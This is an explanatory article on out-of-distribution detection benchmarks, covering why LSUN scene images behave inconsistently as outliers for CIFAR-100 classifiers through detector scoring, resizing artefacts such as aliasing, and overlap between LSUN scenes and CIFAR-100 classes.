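# Why scene images such as LSUN can be hard to reject in CIFAR-100 open-set benchmarks

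## CIFAR-100, LSUN and how outlier detectors are scored

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of the classes in its training data, even if the picture shows none of them. To study this weakness, researchers often train a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and test whether it can reject photographs from LSUN, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes. Published results for this pair of datasets vary widely. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports one test in which a CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 83.3% of LSUN images as familiar, where random guessing would have accepted 95%. The same network accepted 17.6% in another test, which used a different detector and a different method of reducing the photographs' size.

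### Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection

Open-set recognition means classifying images of known classes correctly while rejecting images of unknown ones. The task is also called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an image belongs to any known class. An image that belongs to none of them is an outlier.

In *Open-world Machine Learning*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) find two differences in how open-set and OOD researchers run their tests. Open-set researchers usually train on some classes of a dataset and use the rest as unknowns. OOD researchers usually train on all the classes and take outliers from a different dataset, often one with unrelated content. Open-set papers also report accuracy on the known classes, while OOD papers concentrate on how well the detector separates known images from outliers.

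Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), who ran about 40 detection methods under common rules in the *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmark, think the two fields have essentially the same goal. They say an ideal classifier both labels known images correctly and separates them from unknown ones, but only the separation is specific to OOD detection. They complain that the separate names have led researchers to develop and compare methods on separate benchmarks.

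The choice of test affects what a good result means. A common open-set test treats six classes of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, as known and the other four as unknown. All the images have the same size and origin, so a detector has little to rely on except what they depict. However, the classifier learns only six classes. A classifier tested on LSUN keeps all 100 of its classes, but LSUN differs from CIFAR-100 both in subject and in how its makers gathered, compressed and shrank the pictures. A detector can score well by picking up either kind of difference, and the score does not show which kind it used.

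### What the two datasets contain

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 600 images each. Alex Krizhevsky divides each class into 500 training images and 100 test images, for totals of 50,000 and 10,000. The classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five related classes. The aquatic mammals superclass, for example, contains beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. The University of Central Florida's page *CIFAR-10 & CIFAR-100* gives the image size as 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the classifier's input is 3,072 numbers per image.

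LSUN has far fewer categories and far larger pictures. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *LSUN*, the 2015 paper that introduced the dataset, released ten scene categories:

- bedroom
- kitchen
- living room
- dining room
- restaurant
- conference room
- classroom
- bridge
- tower
- church (outdoor)

The LSUN team searched Google Images for each scene name combined with 696 adjectives, such as "messy" and "sunny", and kept colour pictures of at least 256 by 256 pixels. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled a sample, a model trained on those labels sorted the images it could classify with confidence, and the team repeated the process on the rest. A later version of the paper, also titled *LSUN* (Yu, Seff and colleagues, 2015), reports 10 million labelled scene images and adds 59 million images in 20 object categories.

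The outlier tests use only a small part of LSUN. Liang and colleagues took the scene test set, 10,000 photographs from the ten categories. Yu and his co-authors had labelled these test images more carefully than the rest. Two workers judged each image, and the researchers then checked by hand every image that at least one worker had marked as positive. Wrong scene labels are therefore an unlikely explanation for odd results. But the workers answered questions such as "Is this a kitchen?", so the labels record only the type of scene, not the objects in it, and some LSUN scenes contain things that CIFAR-100 has classes for.

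LSUN photographs also have to be made smaller before a CIFAR-100 classifier can use them. Fisher Yu's code repository, *LSUN*, supplies them with the shorter side at 256 pixels, eight times the side of a CIFAR-100 image. Researchers have to crop out a patch or shrink the whole picture, and the three versions of LSUN now in circulation come from different ways of doing so.

### From an image to a decision

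Most detectors in this literature work on top of an ordinary classifier. The classifier's layers turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers called features (512 in a ResNet-18, a standard small network). A final layer converts the features into one number per class, called a logit, so a CIFAR-100 classifier produces 100 logits. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The detector computes a score $S(x)$ from the logits or the features. If $S(x)$ is above a threshold $\delta$, the system accepts the image and returns the predicted class. Otherwise it rejects the image as an outlier.

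Below, a higher score means the image looks more like the known classes. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so a high score indicates an outlier.

The oldest of the scores in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Write $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$ for the logits of a classifier with $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one, and MSP takes the largest:

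$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

With 100 classes, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranges from 0.01, when the network assigns every class the same probability, to nearly 1. Researchers treat MSP as the baseline because it requires only the classifier's normal output.

The energy score uses the same logits without turning them into probabilities. In its basic form it is

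$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}$$

Suppose a three-class classifier gives one image the logits 4, 1 and 0, and another the logits 10, 7 and 6. MSP is 0.94 for both images because the gaps between the logits are the same, but the energy score is 4.07 for the first and 10.07 for the second. MSP depends only on how far the top logit is above the others, while the energy score also depends on how large the logits are overall. If outliers tend to produce small logits with one clearly above the rest, the energy score can detect some that MSP misses.

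The Mahalanobis score ignores the logits and looks at the features. Let $h(x)$ be the feature list of image $x$, $\mu_c$ the average feature list of the training images in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary, separately and together, within the classes. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average:

$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = -\min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

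The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales the distance according to how much each feature normally varies within a class. If a feature normally varies by 2, a deviation of 4 counts as two units; if it normally varies by 0.5, the same deviation counts as eight. An image far from every class average gets a very negative score. The formula assumes that the classes form clouds of roughly the same shape around their averages, and the score can fail when they don't. Some versions combine several layers of the network, but the formula above uses only one.

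Liang and colleagues modified MSP to create ODIN, which produced the better of the two LSUN results above. ODIN divides the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. It also changes the input pixels slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. This change tends to raise the scores of known images more than those of outliers, which widens the gap between them.

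### AUROC and FPR95

A detector's score has no natural cutoff between known images and outliers, so papers report two measures of how well the score separates them. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

It is easy to compute by hand for a few images. For example, four known images might have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four outliers might have scores of 0.85, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These images form 16 pairs of one known image and one outlier.

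| Known image | Outliers that score lower | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 2 |

Twelve of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 75%. The calculation is the same for 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images and 10,000 LSUN images, which form 100 million pairs.

FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. Lower is better. Four known images are too few to set a 95% threshold, but they can still illustrate the calculation. A threshold just below 0.4 accepts all four, along with the outliers at 0.85 and 0.5, which gives an error rate of 50%. Raising the threshold to just below 0.7 rejects one known image and lowers the error rate to 25%.

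The same detector can do fairly well on one measure and very badly on the other. Liang and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-100 classifier (a Wide ResNet) on images of pure random noise. MSP reached an AUROC of 84.3%, but its FPR95 was 99.2%. Most known images scored higher than the noise, but nearly all the noise scored higher than the lowest-scoring 5% of known images, which determine the threshold for FPR95.

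The same effect probably contributes to the poor LSUN results. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the DenseNet (another standard network) misclassifies 22.4% of test images when trained and tested on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.8% when trained and tested on CIFAR-10. A classifier that often assigns low confidence to known images needs a low threshold to accept 95% of them. With shrunken LSUN photographs as outliers, the FPR95 of MSP was 33.6% for the CIFAR-10 network and 83.3% for the CIFAR-100 network.

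Their CIFAR-100 results on LSUN, all with the DenseNet, were as follows.

| LSUN version | Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches cut from the photographs | MSP | 83.7% | 69.4% |
| Patches cut from the photographs | ODIN | 96.8% | 17.6% |
| Whole photographs, shrunk | MSP | 70.6% | 83.3% |
| Whole photographs, shrunk | ODIN | 91.5% | 44.0% |

The ODIN rows need some caution because Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the pixel change separately for each outlier set, using 1,000 images held out from that set. Zhang and colleagues count this practice among the errors that make published results too optimistic, since a deployed system would not have samples of the outliers it will encounter. Liang and colleagues say the choice of tuning images appears to matter little. When Zhang and colleagues tuned ODIN on a separate set of outliers, its average AUROC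 on four far-OOD sets was 79.28%, only 1.5 points above MSP. This does not refute the earlier numbers, because they used a different network and LSUN was not among the four sets, but it is a reason not to expect gains of 13 or 21 points elsewhere.

Readers comparing FPR95 across papers also have to check which group each paper counts as positive, because the choice changes what FPR95 measures. Liang and colleagues count known images as positives. *TSRE* (2025), which also tests CIFAR-100 classifiers on cropped and resized LSUN, does the same. Zhang and colleagues count outliers as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of known images that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of outliers. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the sign of the score is also reversed.

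### Near and far outliers

Benchmark builders sort outlier sets into near-OOD, which should resemble the known classes and be hard to reject, and far-OOD, which should differ from them and be easy to reject. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are too varied to judge similarity by meaning, Zhang and colleagues used detector performance and labelled the harder sets near. For CIFAR-100, they used image content. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes) are near because they show particular objects, as CIFAR-100 does, while digits, textures and scenes are far. Because the CIFAR-100 labels are not based on detector performance, a set labelled far may still turn out to be hard to reject.

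Zhang and colleagues found that MSP did slightly worse on the far sets, which were supposed to be easier, with an average AUROC of 77.76% compared with 80.27% on the near sets. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still reports its CIFAR-100 results under the same near and far labels.

LSUN consists of scenes, so by this reasoning it is a far outlier set. *CORE* (2026), which proposes a new detection score, also classifies it as far and gives results for each outlier set separately. The AUROC figures below are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100.

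| Outlier set | Label | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 78.7 | 79.2 | 55.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | near | 79.9 | 80.3 | 61.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | far | 80.3 | 83.5 | 72.8 |
| Places365 (scenes) | far | 77.4 | 77.3 | 62.7 |
| LSUN (scenes) | far | 82.1 | 85.5 | 69.8 |
| iSUN (scenes) | far | 81.3 | 84.4 | 70.1 |
| Textures | far | 78.2 | 79.4 | 76.3 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | far | 68.0 | 73.1 | 61.7 |

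For MSP, the hardest outliers are handwritten digits, which are unrelated in meaning to CIFAR-100 classes such as beavers and dolphins. For the Mahalanobis score, the hardest are the CIFAR-10 images, at 55.8%, not much better than guessing. LSUN is the easiest of the eight sets for both MSP and energy, which counts against treating it as a near outlier in general. Places365 also consists of scene photographs, yet it is harder for MSP than either of the near sets. Because one scene dataset is easier than the near sets and the other is harder, the subject of the pictures cannot be the whole explanation.

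## How shrinking LSUN images to 32 by 32 pixels changes the test

Some of the variation in results comes from how researchers shrink the images. Every test of a CIFAR-100 classifier on LSUN discards most of each photograph, and the results depend on what remains. In one widely used version of LSUN, shrinking added so much false detail that a short formula, without a neural network, can separate most of the images from CIFAR photographs.

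### The three versions of LSUN

A 4:3 photograph of a kitchen in LSUN, as distributed, is 341 pixels wide and 256 high, or 87,296 pixels in total. A CIFAR-100 classifier takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total.

To make LSUN-crop, Liang and colleagues cut a 32-by-32 square from a random place in each of the 10,000 test photographs. The square keeps the original sharpness but covers only about 1% of the photograph. In a kitchen scene, it might show part of a cupboard door or some bare wall, but rarely a whole object.

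LSUN-resize consists of whole photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. In a photograph of a kitchen, the window is still above the sink and the table is still in front, but each new pixel replaces about 85 original ones.

Three years later, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) introduced LSUN-FIX in *CSI*, a paper on training networks to spot unfamiliar images. They pointed out that LSUN-resize contains artificial noise, which they blame on broken image operations. To make LSUN-FIX, they shrank a new set of photographs with the standard resize function in torchvision, PyTorch's image library. They chose 1,000 random images from each of the ten scene categories in LSUN's training set, while LSUN-resize uses images from the test set. The two versions therefore differ in their photographs as well as the shrinking method, but with 10,000 images in each, the method probably matters far more.

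Liang and colleagues explain why cropping and resizing give different results without appealing to noise. They measured each outlier set's distance from CIFAR-100 using the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of images within each set to the average similarity across the two sets. LSUN-crop was the farthest of their five photographic outlier sets. They suggest that a crop contains only local detail, while a resized photograph has an overall composition, as CIFAR-100 images do. Detection tended to get harder as the distance got smaller. On their Wide ResNet, ODIN accepted 39.6% of LSUN-crop images and 56.5% of LSUN-resize images, and the DenseNet results in the previous section show the same pattern.

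This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because LSUN-resize images differ from normal photographs in more than their size.

### Aliasing

Aliasing is false detail that appears when a program samples a picture too coarsely. Nearest-neighbour interpolation is the crudest way to shrink a picture. To reduce one to an eighth of its width and height, it keeps one pixel from each 8-by-8 block and discards the other 63. Detail finer than the gaps between the kept pixels can then turn into false detail in the smaller picture instead of vanishing.

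Suppose a photograph 256 pixels wide shows a fence with a post every nine pixels, and the program shrinks it by keeping every eighth pixel. If one kept pixel falls on the left edge of a post, the next falls one pixel short of the following post's left edge, and the one after that falls two pixels short. This pattern repeats every nine kept pixels, so the fence's 28 posts become three or four broad bands that were not in the scene.

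Irregular texture, such as foliage or carpet, turns into speckle because neighbouring pixels in the small picture come from places eight pixels apart in the large one, and their brightness may have little in common. A better method averages each block, so brightness changes gradually across the small picture.

Shrinking an image by keeping single pixels can leave much stronger speckle than averaging blocks of pixels. If we assume, as a simplification, that the brightness of each pixel in a patch of texture varies independently with variance $\sigma^2$, then keeping single pixels gives an expected squared difference of $2\sigma^2$ between two neighbours in the small picture. If the program averages blocks of 64 pixels instead, each average has variance $\sigma^2/64$, and the expected squared difference is $2\sigma^2/64$. By this measure, keeping single pixels makes the speckle 64 times as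 strong. Pixels in real photographs are not independent, so the true ratio is smaller, but keeping single pixels still leaves more speckle.

Researchers disagree about which resizing method produced the fault. Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, consider nearest-neighbour interpolation the closest match to LSUN-resize. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, blame linear interpolation. They say earlier papers often used it, and it left severe aliasing when they tried it.

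Both methods can cause the same damage. Plain linear interpolation calculates each new pixel from the four nearest old ones, so in an eightfold reduction it ignores 60 of the 64 pixels in each block. Some software avoids this by averaging over a wider area as the reduction gets larger, but some doesn't, so the method's name alone isn't enough to tell whether a set has artefacts. Anirudh and Thiagarajan cite a comparison of image libraries by Parmar and colleagues, who found that the bicubic method in Pillow, a Python library, avoided aliasing most reliably.

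### A score that measures only smoothness

Tack and colleagues wanted to know whether the noise was strong enough to give LSUN-resize away by itself. They used the total variation of an image, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}} \left(x^{(i)} - x^{(j)}\right)^2$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is one value in the image, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs. The smoothness score is the distance between an image's total variation and the average over the $M$ training images $x_1, \dots, x_M$:

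$$s_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \left|\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{TV}(x_m)\right|$$

Unlike the scores in the previous section, a high value here indicates an outlier.

A row of four pixels with values 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 has a total variation of 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A speckled row with values 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 has a total variation of 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36 = 1.49. The score is the distance from the training average, so if that average were 0.10, the smooth row would score 0.08, the speckled row 1.39 and a completely flat row 0.10. Total variation can't go below zero, which limits how much smoother than average an image can be, but an image can be much rougher than average.

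Tack and colleagues ran the score with CIFAR-10 as the known classes.

| Outlier set | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---|
| LSUN-resize | 95.70% |
| ImageNet, resized in the same faulty way | 90.53% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 85.88% |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.14% |
| LSUN-FIX | 44.13% |

On LSUN-resize, the smoothness score does about as well as MSP, which reached 95.4% with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 in the study by Liang and colleagues. The smoothness score is useless on LSUN-FIX, where its result of 44.13% means that the images are, if anything, slightly closer to the average smoothness of CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-10's own test images are.

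Tack and colleagues did not repeat the test with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, but LSUN-resize would probably stand out from CIFAR-100 as well. The score barely separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, so the two datasets must be about equally smooth. A high AUROC on this score shows that two datasets differ in smoothness, but the SVHN result is a reminder that the subject matter could be the cause. The drop from 95.70% to 44.13% points to the shrinking method because both figures are for the same ten kinds of scene.

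### Three bell curves fitted to pixel values

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, had already found that a very simple model could do well on these tests. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussian distributions (bell curves) to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 in each colour channel, and counted an image as an outlier if its values were improbable under the mixture. The model contains no information about shapes or objects.

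They report average precision rather than AUROC. To calculate it, they rank all the test images from most to least suspicious. For each outlier, they find the share of outliers among the images ranked up to and including it, then average those shares. If there are as many outliers as known images, a random order gives about 50%.

| Outlier set | Average precision of the pixel mixture |
|---|---|
| LSUN-resize | 99.77% |
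| iSUN | 99.21% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.03% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.84% |
| LSUN-crop | 58.06% |

Ahmed and Courville do not explain the high figures. The mixture does not compare neighbouring pixels, so it cannot measure speckle directly. The figures may be high because keeping single pixels preserves very dark and very bright values that averaging would have softened. The Tiny ImageNet crops fit this idea, because those pictures had already been shrunk once before they were cropped.

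They do explain the low figure for LSUN-crop. They looked at the patches and found that most had uniform colour and texture, with little structure. Such patches look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, but a model of pixel values can assign them a higher probability than the photographs it was fitted to. Nalisnick and colleagues had reported the same effect in neural networks that estimate how probable an image is.

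The arithmetic is easiest with a single bell curve. Let it have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, fitted to the known images. The log-probability of a pixel value $v$ falls with its squared distance from the mean:

$$\log p(v) = -\frac{(v-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right)$$

Across the known images, the squared distance averages $\sigma^2$. Now take a patch whose values have mean $m+d$ and standard deviation $\tau$. Their squared distance from $m$ averages $\tau^2+d^2$. The patch's average advantage over the known images, per pixel value, is

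$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\tau^2+d^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is positive whenever $\tau^2+d^2$ is less than $\sigma^2$. A patch of wall with average brightness ($d=0$) and half the usual spread ($\tau=\sigma/2$) gains 0.375 per value. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gain in log-probability totals 1,152. The most probable image under this model is a flat square of the average colour. Patches that are much brighter or darker than average have a large $d$ and are still improbable, which may be why the result was 58% rather than far below 50%.

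The same patches are easy to detect with a different measurement, the amount of edge in the image. Ahmed and Courville found that this alone gives an average precision of about 87.5% on LSUN-crop. LSUN-crop has few edges, while LSUN-resize has a lot of false fine detail, so a method can score well on a benchmark that includes both by using two crude measurements unrelated to recognising objects.

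They also tested the pixel mixture using only CIFAR-10 images. They held out one class at a time as the unknown, so about 10% of the test images were outliers and guessing would give an average precision of about 10%. The mixture averaged 11.17%, only slightly better than guessing. Its near-perfect results on LSUN-resize therefore reflect differences between the datasets.

Ahmed and Courville argue that an object classifier should tolerate damaged pictures while still flagging unfamiliar objects, because cameras and compression vary in practice. A detector that relies on aliasing would also reject a badly shrunk photograph of a beaver, which is one of CIFAR-100's own classes.

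### Changing only the resizing method

Smoothness scores and pixel mixtures show that the artefacts are strong enough to detect, but not how much they help the detectors that researchers use. Anirudh and Thiagarajan tested this more directly. They shrank the 10,000 LSUN test images with four methods in Pillow and gave each set to the same detectors on a ResNet-34.

Besides MSP and the energy score, they tested a method that uses Gram matrices to check whether patterns of activity inside the network differ from those in training. They also tested their own method, AMP. An AMP network receives the difference between each image and a randomly chosen training image. The detector repeats this with several training images and lowers its confidence when the predictions disagree.

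The results with CIFAR-100 as the known classes are below. Each cell gives FPR95 and then AUROC.

| Resizing method | MSP | Energy | Gram matrices | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 69.0% / 83.8% | 52.4% / 89.3% | 38.7% / 94.4% | 51.1% / 90.5% |
| Bilinear | 80.0% / 79.6% | 84.9% / 74.9% | 78.1% / 79.0% | 75.4% / 81.2% |
| Bicubic | 84.0% / 79.9% | 83.3% / 75.7% | 77.6% / 80.0% | 74.0% / 81.7% |
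| Lanczos | 84.0% / 80.5% | 81.4% / 76.8% | 76.0% / 81.5% | 71.8% / 82.7% |

Every detector does much better on the nearest-neighbour images, the only ones in which Anirudh and Thiagarajan expect aliasing. The three smoother methods give similar results. Every row uses the same photographs, so scene content cannot explain the gap.

The resizing method also affects which detector looks best. On the nearest-neighbour images, the energy score accepts 16.6 percentage points fewer outliers than MSP. On the bilinear images it accepts 4.9 points more, and its AUROC is lower than MSP's with all three smoother resizing methods. Gram matrices lead by a wide margin on the nearest-neighbour images but fall behind AMP on the others. Anirudh and Thiagarajan invented AMP, so the ranking on the smoother images favours their own method, but the other three detectors' drop in performance on those images does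 not depend on AMP.

With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the effect on Gram matrices is even larger. They accept 1.8% of the nearest-neighbour images and 46.2% of the bilinear ones, while the rate for MSP rises only from 41.5% to 47.8%. A likely reason is that MSP uses only the final class probabilities. The network is trained to classify objects, so these probabilities need not contain much information about speckle. Gram matrices use the inner layers, some of which respond to fine texture.

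Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by shrinking all their outliers with the Lanczos method. With a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC of five detectors on LSUN ranged only from 72.5% to 75.1%. All five found LSUN harder than Tiny ImageNet, house numbers or textures. In the *CORE* results in the previous section, LSUN was the easiest of eight sets for MSP and energy. This reversal shows that the difficulty of "LSUN" varies between benchmarks, though the resizing method may not be the only reason, because the networks also differ.

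### Why LSUN-resize can still be hard

LSUN-resize is hard for some detectors to reject. MSP accepted most of it in the study by Liang and colleagues, and Anirudh and Thiagarajan got a similar result when they tested the original LSUN-resize and LSUN-crop on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

| Detector | LSUN-resize, FPR95 | LSUN-resize, AUROC | LSUN-crop, FPR95 | LSUN-crop, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
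| MSP | 82.4% | 75.4% | 66.5% | 83.8% |
| ODIN | 72.0% | 81.8% | 55.6% | 87.7% |
| Energy | 79.5% | 79.2% | 35.3% | 93.5% |
| AMP | 61.7% | 85.6% | 4.2% | 99.2% |

All four network-based detectors have more trouble with LSUN-resize than with LSUN-crop. This is the reverse of the pixel mixture's results, where LSUN-resize was almost trivial to reject and LSUN-crop was close to impossible. A score calculated from the network's output can miss most of the aliasing in the images. The energy score also does much worse on LSUN-resize than on the nearest-neighbour images in the interpolation study, where it accepted 52.4%, but the networks were different, and nearest-neighbour shrinking in Pillow may not reproduce the original fault exactly.

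Some detectors that use the network's features behave more like the pixel mixture. *FodFoM* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training classifiers with artificially generated outliers, compares many detectors on both older versions of LSUN. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 92.38% on LSUN-resize but only 74.55% on LSUN-crop. MSP does slightly better on the crops (95.40% against 93.84%). Flat patches may produce weak features that lie close to the class averages, just as their pixel values lie close to the middle of the bell curve, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

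Both versions were still in use in *TSRE*, five years after Tack and colleagues published the corrected set.

### The Mahalanobis detector's fall from 98.2% to 51.76%

In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) compare results on the old and corrected LSUN images. They quote a published AUROC of 98.2% for the Mahalanobis detector with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and LSUN as the outliers. When they tested the detector on LSUN-FIX, the corrected version, its AUROC was 51.76%, close to guessing. They dropped the detector from the rest of their comparison and concluded that the literature greatly overestimates detection performance on LSUN.

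Their conclusion may well be right, but this pair of numbers is weak evidence for how much the resizing contributed, because several other things changed:

- Kim and colleagues trained on only 40 of the 100 classes, with 18,000 training images.
- They used a ResNet-18, and the published result may come from a different network.
- They tuned detectors on a separate set of Tiny ImageNet pictures, after removing classes that overlap with CIFAR-100.

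The tuning could matter a great deal because the Mahalanobis detector, as Wang and colleagues describe it, adds up distances from several layers of the network and learns how much weight to give each layer from a validation set that includes outliers. If that set contains images from LSUN-resize, the detector can learn to favour the layers that respond most strongly to aliasing. The test by Kim and colleagues had neither the aliasing nor advance access to the test outliers, and their result does not separate the effects of these two differences.

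Other results suggest that better shrinking alone does not reduce the Mahalanobis detector to chance level. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Cho, Seol and Lee, 2021) reports an AUROC of 87.9% for this detector, compared with 84.3% for MSP. The known classes are CIFAR-10 and the outlier set is LSUN(F), which appears to mean LSUN-FIX. This result does not contradict the 51.76%, because CIFAR-10 is an easier starting point than 40 classes of CIFAR-100, but it makes resizing unlikely to explain the entire fall.

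The interpolation study gives a rough idea of how much resizing alone can change the results. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the AUROC of Gram matrices, a detector that also relies on the inner layers, fell from 94.4% on nearest-neighbour images to 79.0% on bilinear ones. That loss of 15.4 points is about a third of the 46.4-point gap between the two Mahalanobis results, but the loss for Mahalanobis could be larger or smaller. Measuring it would require keeping the network, the 100 known classes and the tuning fixed, and replacing only LSUN-resize with properly shrunk versions of the same photographs.

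## LSUN scenes that contain CIFAR-100 classes

Resizing LSUN images more carefully removes false detail but doesn't change what they show, and some of them show things that CIFAR-100 has classes for. If a classifier accepts an LSUN photograph of a bridge and labels it "bridge", the label is right, but the usual test scores it as an error because every LSUN image counts as an outlier.

### Where the two datasets overlap

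CIFAR-100 has five classes of household furniture, five of electrical devices and five of large man-made outdoor things, so every LSUN category has something in common with at least one CIFAR-100 class.

| LSUN category | Related CIFAR-100 classes | Type of overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | bridge | Same class name |
| Bedroom | bed, lamp, wardrobe | Known objects in the scene |
| Living room | couch, table, lamp, television | Known objects in the scene |
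| Dining room | table, chair, plate | Known objects in the scene |
| Restaurant | table, chair, man, woman | Known objects in the scene |
| Conference room | table, chair | Known objects in the scene |
| Classroom | chair, boy, girl | Known objects in the scene |
| Kitchen | bowl, bottle, plate | Known objects, often small |
| Tower | skyscraper, castle | Resemblance |
| Church (outdoor) | castle, house | Resemblance |

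Bridge is the only class name that LSUN and CIFAR-100 share. LSUN's bridge images may differ from CIFAR-100's in viewpoint or distance, but they still show bridges, so a classifier that rejects one has failed to recognize a known class.

The indoor categories are less clear because the LSUN label describes the room, not the objects visible in it. Nearly every bedroom contains a bed, but the bed may fill half the picture or just stick out from behind a door. Small objects nearly vanish when the picture is shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. In a photograph of 341 by 256 pixels, a chair 40 pixels wide and 60 high ends up about 4 pixels by 8. LSUN-crop probably contains far fewer recognisable known objects than the versions made from whole photographs, because its patches rarely show a whole object.

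Tower and church scenes mostly resemble known classes without containing them. A bell tower is neither a skyscraper nor a castle, so a classifier that accepts it as either is wrong. There are exceptions, since some skyscrapers are called towers and many castles have towers.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) studied the same problem in outlier sets for ImageNet. It uses the term categorical contamination when the outlier label matches a known class or names a subset of one, as with bridge. Incidental contamination means that a known object appears in a picture with some other label, such as a plane in a picture of the sky. Bedrooms fall under incidental contamination, even though the known object, a bed, appears in almost every picture.

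### Relabelling the test images

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to remove the overlap by sorting test images by what they show, regardless of their source dataset. They object to benchmarks that require a detector to tell CIFAR dogs from ImageNet dogs. A detector can only do that by detecting differences in how the two datasets were made, and they see no practical use in doing so.

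The relabelling had two steps. The first was to find whole categories in each outlier set that match a known class and mark every image in them as known. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, for example, the Tiny ImageNet categories for Persian cats and Chihuahuas count as cat and dog. The second was to search the other categories for individual images that show a known class under an unrelated label, such as a dog in a green bucket.

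With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, they treated 2,429 of the 10,000 LSUN test images as known and left 7,571 as outliers. They report that a ResNet-18 has an accuracy of 76.65% on CIFAR-100's own test images and 76.10% on those images combined with the 2,429 from LSUN. The combined accuracy is equivalent to about 9,458 correct answers out of 12,429. Of these, 7,665 are for CIFAR-100 images, so the classifier must have labelled about 1,793 of the 2,429 LSUN images correctly. The last column of the table gives the result of the same calculation for each outlier set.

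| Outlier set | Test images | Treated as known | Share | Accuracy on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 2,502 | 25.0% | 41% |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2,429 | 24.3% | 74% |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 2,727 | 7.5% | 81% |

The classifier does almost as well on the relabelled LSUN images as on CIFAR-100 images, so it evidently recognises known classes in most of them. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this, because there are 100 classes to choose from.

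The share for LSUN is more than three times the share for Places365 because LSUN has only ten categories, so a single matching category makes up a large part of the set. Places365 has 365 categories, many of them unrelated to anything in CIFAR-100. Overlap can't explain why Places365 was harder than LSUN in the *CORE* results, since LSUN has the larger overlap.

The amount of overlap also depends heavily on the known classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, Yang and colleagues moved only 2 LSUN images, compared with 1,305 from Places365. CIFAR-10 has no bridge or furniture classes, but it does have cars, trucks and ships. One would expect more than two of the 10,000 LSUN photographs, which include bridge scenes, to contain a vehicle or boat, so Yang and colleagues probably ignored small objects in the background.

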